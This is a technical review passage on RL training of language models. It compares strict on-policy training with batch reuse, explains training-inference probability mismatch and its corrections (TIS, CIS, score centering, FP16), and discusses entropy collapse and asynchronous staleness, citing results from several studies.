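The two language model studies with gains from extra passes generated relatively few answers. DASH generated about 144,000 (three passes through 12,000 problems, with four answers per problem), and the programming runs generated about 105,000. At Skywork, the strict on-policy baseline generated 2.8 million answers and overtook the runs with reuse only later in training. Because the two studies compared runs with equal budgets, in hours or in generated answers, the runs with reuse took more optimizer steps. The gains therefore don't show that training on an old answer improves the model as much as training on a new one.

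Most of the successful runs also changed how the trainer handles large ratios, through clip-higher, CISPO's weights, SIS or perhaps the higher c. Adding updates to plain GRPO may therefore not produce the same results.

Huang, Jin and Li and their colleagues report accuracy for these comparisons but not pass@k at large k, so a loss of varied solutions could have gone unnoticed. The programming study gives one hint of such a loss, since its measure of entropy ended at 0.66 with three passes and 0.92 with one. The run stopped after 103 batches, about when entropy collapsed in the NVIDIA team's early runs with reuse.

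## What strict on-policy training leaves unsolved

Taking one update per batch keeps answers from going out of date, but it doesn't guarantee stable training. The software that generates answers and the software that computes gradients give slightly different probabilities to the same token, and this alone has made strict on-policy runs collapse. Developers can correct for the difference or remove it. Entropy can also fall to nearly zero even when the answers are fresh, depending on the model and the settings. Strict on-policy training also wastes time, because hardware sits idle while the longest answer finishes. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait, but they train on out-of-date answers even if they use each one only once.

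### Crashes with one update per batch

Researchers at ByteDance ran into the numerical problem while training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four GRPO runs with 1,024 rollouts per batch (64 prompts with 16 answers each) and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The on-policy runs took one update on the whole batch, and the off-policy runs took four updates on mini-batches of 256. All four runs improved steadily for a while before the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed.

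The usual fixes didn't help. The on-policy runs crashed too, so batch reuse couldn't be the whole explanation, and the researchers began to suspect the software the algorithm ran on.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Most developers run the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers as fast as possible, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic in a different order. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. The order can also depend on how many answers a GPU processes at once. The rounding differences add up from layer to layer.

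*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The training and inference engines agreed almost exactly on most tokens in a sentence, but after "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. During training of a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could approach 1, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.7.

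Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, split the importance ratio into two factors:

π_θ / μ_old = ( π_old / μ_old ) × ( π_θ / π_old ).

Here μ_old is the probability from the inference engine at generation, π_old is the training engine's probability with the same weights, and π_θ is the training engine's current probability. The factor containing μ_old measures the mismatch between the engines, and the other factor measures staleness. One update per batch fixes the staleness factor at 1 but doesn't change the mismatch.

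The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different sub-networks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the differences in an ordinary model were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large, especially where the engines had chosen different sub-networks in many layers.

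Yu and colleagues also show how the mismatch depends on a token's probability. If the training engine gives a token probability p and the inference engine gives it q, then

k = p / q = p + (1 − p) exp(ε),

where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for that token. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of 2, so exp(ε) = 2. A token with p = 0.01 then has a ratio of 1.99, and one with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.01. In their measurements, ε itself hardly depended on the token's probability. Rare tokens therefore have the most variable ratios here, just as they do when the data are stale.

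### A strict on-policy run without mismatch

When a run with mismatch crashes, the mismatch may not be the cause. To test whether it is, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the training engine's model code and computes every sum in a fixed order. The two engines then produce bitwise identical probabilities.

A Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights was trained with plain REINFORCE, using one update per batch, once with vLLM as the inference engine and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the model improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 reward of 0.534. Training was also much more stable with VeXact for a 1.7-billion-weight model that wasn't a mixture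 of experts. Only the inference engine differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that a mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer can make training fail even when every batch is fresh.

They then trained the small model using GRPO with four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell in both of the usual implementations:

- **Recomputation** takes the denominator of the importance ratio from the training engine. The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. The denominator ignores the probabilities that actually produced the answers.
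- **Bypass** takes the denominator from the inference engine. The reward fell to about 0.4. The denominator is now right, but the optimizer still improves the training engine's version of the policy, and the inference engine doesn't always follow. In a separate test on the first ten steps of training, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

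Four updates per batch caused no visible instability once the probabilities matched. Some failures that developers blame on reuse may come from a mismatch in these probabilities, perhaps amplified by the extra updates. But the experiment used a small model and mathematics problems, and measured reward rather than entropy or diversity.

Mismatch doesn't ruin every run, at least not quickly. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared correction methods with one update per batch and had trouble finding natural setups in which the best methods differed significantly within a few GPU hours, so they added severe quantization and staleness to bring out the differences. Short tests can miss the problem, though, as with the mixture-of-experts run with vLLM, which looked healthy for its first 280 steps.

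### Detecting mismatch during training

Developers can measure mismatch by storing the inference engine's probability for each token, having the training engine score the same answers, and comparing the two. They usually track the average and the largest difference in log-probability, or the KL divergence between the engines. Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch*, the documentation of a training library, also describes the effective sample size,

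ESS = 1 / E[ ( w / E[w] )² ],

where w is the importance weight. If all weights are equal, ESS is 1. If half of them are 0.5 and half are 1.5, it is 0.8, so the batch is about as informative as an equally weighted batch of 80% of its size.

The KL divergence between successive versions of the policy can't detect a disagreement between the training and inference engines, because both probabilities used to estimate it come from the training engine. In the GRPO runs with recomputation, two common estimates of this divergence stayed close to those of the VeXact run for about 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

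### Correcting the ratios

The simplest remedy multiplies each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio k. This is the right correction for the choice of that token, but a few very large ratios can dominate the batch. Yu and colleagues calculate that, for a trained mixture-of-experts model, weighting by the exact ratio makes their upper bound on the gradient's squared error more than 20 times as large as it is with no weighting. Practical methods therefore limit the ratio and accept some bias.

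| Method | Treatment of a token with mismatch ratio k |
|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | Weight min(k, C), with a fixed cap C |
| IcePop | Weight k if it lies between two limits, otherwise 0 |
| Sequence masking | Removes the whole answer if its combined ratio is beyond a limit |
| Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) | Weight min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p)) |

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced TIS in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* and report that it stabilizes training even when the inference engine uses very low precision. The fixed cap in TIS acts mostly on rare tokens, because their ratios vary most. Yu and colleagues' method, CIS, makes the cap tighter for likely tokens. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.99 for a token with p = 0.01 and 1.01 for one with p = 0.99, so the same disagreement in log-odds reaches the cap in both cases. CIS had the highest average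 over five mathematics tests on all three mixture-of-experts models that Yu and colleagues trained.

Such corrections are also delicate. In CIS, the cap for near-certain tokens was so close to 1 that rounding in the stored log-probabilities triggered it. Average accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 29.0% until 1 − p was given a minimum of 0.005.

Corrections for single tokens don't account for how the mismatch changes the text before them. A single weight for the whole answer is unbiased but, as with stale data, varies too much when answers are long, so Li and Liu (2025) recommend truncating it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the possible error in the classical guarantees of improvement grows with the square of the answer's length, so they guarantee nothing for answers of thousands of tokens. The paper derives tighter bounds, which give a meaningful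 guarantee for long answers if every answer that violates a limit is removed.

According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted their geometric sequence masking, which measures an answer by the geometric mean of its token ratios, as GSPO does. Swift offers a sequence mask that removes an answer only if it exceeds a threshold and also has a negative advantage, so the mask always keeps successful answers.

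In the VeXact comparison, the best correction combined TIS with sequence masking. Its reward came close to that of the exact run, which had no mismatch. This suggests that both isolated bad tokens and small differences spread over a whole answer do harm. But the researchers could judge their thresholds against the exact run, and most developers don't have one.

Marek and Ryabinin avoid ratios altogether by using score centering. The average of ∇log π is zero if the samples come from π, but not if they come from a mismatched distribution. Suppose the training engine gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the inference engine samples them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The derivative of log π with respect to the logit of the first token is +0.5 when that token is sampled and −0.5 when the other is. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Even if both tokens have the same positive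 advantage, training would keep raising the probability of the one that the inference engine samples more often. Score centering subtracts this average from the gradient and keeps the part that depends on differences in reward.

### Matching the arithmetic

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but low precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using FP16 instead, which has a narrower range but higher precision. The log-probability of a token with probability 0.01 is about −4.6. Near that value, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.031 apart, while neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.004 apart.

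The narrow range of FP16 could turn small gradients into zeros. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number before the update. If the gradients overflow, the software lowers the number automatically. Common training libraries include loss scaling, so switching to FP16 usually takes only a few lines of code.

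Using the same low precision in both engines can also help. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that when mixture-of-experts models generated answers in the 8-bit format FP8 and trained in BF16, the mismatch grew with model size. Running both engines in FP8 removed the part of the mismatch caused by the difference in precision.

Training and inference engines that produce bitwise-identical results eliminate the mismatch between them. Besides VeXact, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates such a setup for a model with 1.7 billion weights. These engines are slower because fixing the order of every sum rules out some inference optimizations.

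*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the size of the mismatch depends on where the model is in weight space, and that smaller updates suppress it. The paper therefore disputes that mismatch is just a fixed amount of rounding noise, and proposes a learning-rate schedule as a remedy. If this holds more widely, experiments that change the number or size of updates may change both mismatch and staleness.

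### Qwen's recipes for one to eight updates

Zheng and colleagues explain why token-level ratios work at all if both mismatch and staleness are small. Write each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t. The ratio for the whole answer is then

(1 + δ_1)(1 + δ_2) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T,

because products of small numbers are smaller still. On the right-hand side, each token contributes separately, which is what a token-level objective assumes. The approximation gets worse when the ratios move away from 1 for either reason, and also when the answer gets longer.

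The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights and took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The model generated answers of up to 32,768 tokens in FP8 and trained in BF16, a deliberately hard test. Every update averaged over 1,024 answers, so changing the number of updates per batch (1, 2, 4 or 8) changed the age of the answers but not the gradient noise.

With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with a capped mismatch ratio was the most stable method and scored best. Without the ratio, training collapsed quickly and entropy dropped sharply. An entropy collapse in a strict on-policy run can therefore come from a numerical fault.

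With more updates per batch, the runs also needed clipping and Routing Replay, which makes the training engine reuse an earlier choice of sub-networks. One version, R2, reuses the choice the training engine made before the first update. Another, R3, reuses the inference engine's choice, which also reduces the mismatch between the two engines.

| Updates per batch | Best recipe | What happened otherwise |
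|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mismatch ratio alone | Adding R3 brought no gain |
| 2 | Clipping and R2 | Leaving out either one led to early collapse |
| 4 | Clipping and R3 | Leaving out clipping or replay led to early collapse; R2 scored lower |
| 8 | Clipping and R3 | R2 eventually became unstable |

A drawback of Routing Replay is that it trains the model with sub-networks that its router might no longer select. R2 leaves the selection unchanged until after the first update, whereas R3 can change it from the start. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why R2 works better with two updates per batch and R3 works better with more.

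Strict training needed the simplest recipe to become stable, but once stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores. This weakens the case for strict on-policy training as a way to raise accuracy, at least for developers with the resources to find the right recipe. The experiments covered only mathematics and reported average accuracy, so the runs may still have differed in pass@k.

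Zheng and colleagues at Qwen clip by the staleness factor alone, π_θ / π_old, so their clipping has no effect with one update. The later paper *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the limit must instead refer to the inference engine's probabilities. Such a limit can act on the first update, because the ratio already differs from 1. In the paper's tests, Qwen's clipping rule let the mismatch grow until performance collapsed, and so did methods without any limit, even at very small learning rates. The paper's own method stayed stable, but it collapsed when the researchers switched its reference point to the training engine. Qwen's results partly agree, since the rule also failed in the team's own runs with two and four updates without Routing Replay.

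### Entropy can collapse on fresh answers

Even with perfect arithmetic, the policy gradient usually lowers entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* derives an approximate rule for the change at one position,

ΔH ∝ −E[ π × A × L ],

where π is the token's probability, A its advantage and L its log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position. The formula assumes that an update on one token doesn't affect the others. Rewarding a token that is already likely makes the distribution narrower, and rewarding an unlikely one makes it broader. A good pretrained model tends to give correct continuations a high probability, so A and L are positively correlated and entropy falls. Fresh answers don't change this. Repeated updates amplify it.

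*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, which proposes the OPEFO method described earlier, compares GRPO with one and eight updates per batch of 256 answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy followed almost the same curve in both runs, starting at about 0.25, dropping sharply within 50 steps and soon approaching zero.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two models. The last two columns are pass@k on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

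| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 65.6 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 8 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 63.3 |
| GRPO | 1 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 66.5 |
| OPEFO | 1 | 52.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 68.4 |

Strict on-policy GRPO beat the version with eight updates by about 5 points on both models. Higher entropy can't explain this lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since both runs lost entropy at the same pace. Gradient noise may explain part of it, because each of the eight updates averaged over only 32 answers. At 64 attempts, the lead shrank to 0.9 points, or about a quarter of a problem. Each method's checkpoint was also chosen by its average score on the same tests, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

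OPEFO added 2.3 and 1.8 points to the strict baseline and kept entropy stable. Balancing both groups of tokens mattered. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, strengthening only the entropy-raising updates scored 50.8, and weakening only the entropy-lowering ones scored 50.3, both close to the strict baseline of 50.1. (The paper's table for this comparison lists 45.5 for the strict run, which is the main table's score for eight updates, so the gains look larger there.)

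The fast collapse contrasts with the Skywork experiments, where no strict on-policy run lost its entropy early. Batch size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Skywork's smallest strict run also used 256 answers per update. The starting model is a more plausible explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B specializes in mathematics and began with little entropy, so the correlation between advantage and probability may have been strong. The strict runs in the OPEFO paper also used a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶, which is √8 (about 2.8) times the rate in the runs with eight updates, to allow for the larger number of answers per update.

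### RLOO with better numerical precision

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Apple and MIT, classifies RLOO with one update on the whole batch as strictly on-policy. It classifies methods such as GRPO and GSPO as weakly on-policy because they make several updates on each batch while staying close to the policy that generated it. The weakly on-policy runs made two passes over each batch, split into mini-batches of 128 or 256 rollouts.

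The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks with software tools and unit tests check the result. They also trained the smaller model on AIME-style problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Entropy fell by almost 90% with GRPO and by considerably less with RLOO. After the researchers switched from BF16 to FP16, the best checkpoint of the larger model trained with RLOO completed 79% of the normal AppWorld test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the highest published scores when they submitted the paper. The researchers conclude that strictly on-policy RLOO performed best overall once they had fixed the numerical problems.

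One of those problems affects only runs that clip. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before it computes the importance ratio. Rounding errors in a logarithm don't cancel after exponentiation, so the ratio comes out slightly too high on average. This average bias is small, below 0.01% for a token with probability 0.01, but rounding also affects clipping. In a count of clipped tokens, more hit the upper limit and fewer hit the lower one with rounding than without. This shift is the opposite of what clip-higher does, and it lowers entropy.

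With FP16 and unrounded log-probabilities, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Rounding could therefore cause some of the entropy loss that other studies attribute to batch reuse.

The paper proposes two entropy controls. REPO changes the advantage to

A′ = A − β L,

with L as above. Suppose β is 0.1 and L is −3 for a rare token. Its advantage then rises by 0.3, so the model learns more from a rare success and avoids a rare failure less strongly. A controller compares entropy with its value in the first batch. It doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is too low, halves it when entropy is too high, and can reverse its direction.

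ADAPO instead adjusts the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32. At each iteration, the limit's distance above 1 grows by 5% if entropy is below its starting value and shrinks by 5% otherwise. Unlike ADAPO, which relies on clipping, REPO also works with one update per batch.

Both controls outperformed the ordinary versions of GRPO and DAPO. The researchers also tested whether trained models could still learn a new task, by training them on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order, with three random seeds. Models trained with DAPO or REPO kept exploring, but those trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, a problem that may not show up in a final score on one task.

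### Waiting for the longest answer

The wait for the longest answer in each batch can leave much of the hardware idle. Suppose answers average 10,000 tokens, the longest has 32,000, and the hardware generates all of them side by side at the same speed. The average slot then stands empty for 22,000/32,000, or 69%, of the generation time. (Real systems lose less, because the remaining answers speed up as others finish.)

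Reusing the batch doesn't remove this wait. In the OPEFO experiments, a batch took 149 seconds with one update and 158 with eight. The number of updates also made little difference in the Skywork timings.

In an asynchronous system, finished answers enter a queue, and the trainer takes the next batch from it while the inference engine continues with older weights. The resulting staleness differs from that of batch reuse in several ways:

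- **The first update may already be stale.** With a reused batch, the first update is always fresh. In an asynchronous run, the weights can change several times before the trainer first sees an answer.
- **Each answer may be used only once.** Asynchronous training doesn't by itself repeat the accidental features of an answer, as several passes do.
- **Long answers tend to be older.** If the weights change every 4 minutes, an answer that takes 12 minutes is about three updates old when it is finished. Hard problems that need long reasoning may therefore have the stalest data.
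- **One answer can come from several policies.** Some systems load new weights in the middle of an answer. They have to store the probability of each token at generation, because no single version of the model produced the whole text.

In simple cases, asynchronous training resembles splitting a large batch into several updates. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a setup where the inference engine keeps the same weights for R updates while the trainer takes one update on each new batch. Ignoring queue delays, the answers are between 0 and R − 1 updates old, exactly as they would be if the trainer had split one large batch into R parts. Experiments with splitting are therefore a rough guide to how much lag training can tolerate.

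How stale the training answers can safely be depends on the correction, the task, the model and how far each update moves the policy. A lag of one update did no visible harm to the chatbot that Noukhovitch and colleagues trained on preferences. Qwen's runs with eight updates per batch used answers up to seven updates old and still reached about the same peak as strict training, but only with clipping, R3 and a mismatch ratio. *Regularized Score Centering* reports that score centering can perform worse as staleness increases, both on the Countdown puzzle and for a mixture-of-experts model on mathematics.

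Asynchronous runs also have both mismatch and staleness, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO's clipping helps against staleness but fails against numerical mismatch. Developers who make the engines agree before allowing any lag can at least tell which of the two causes a failure.
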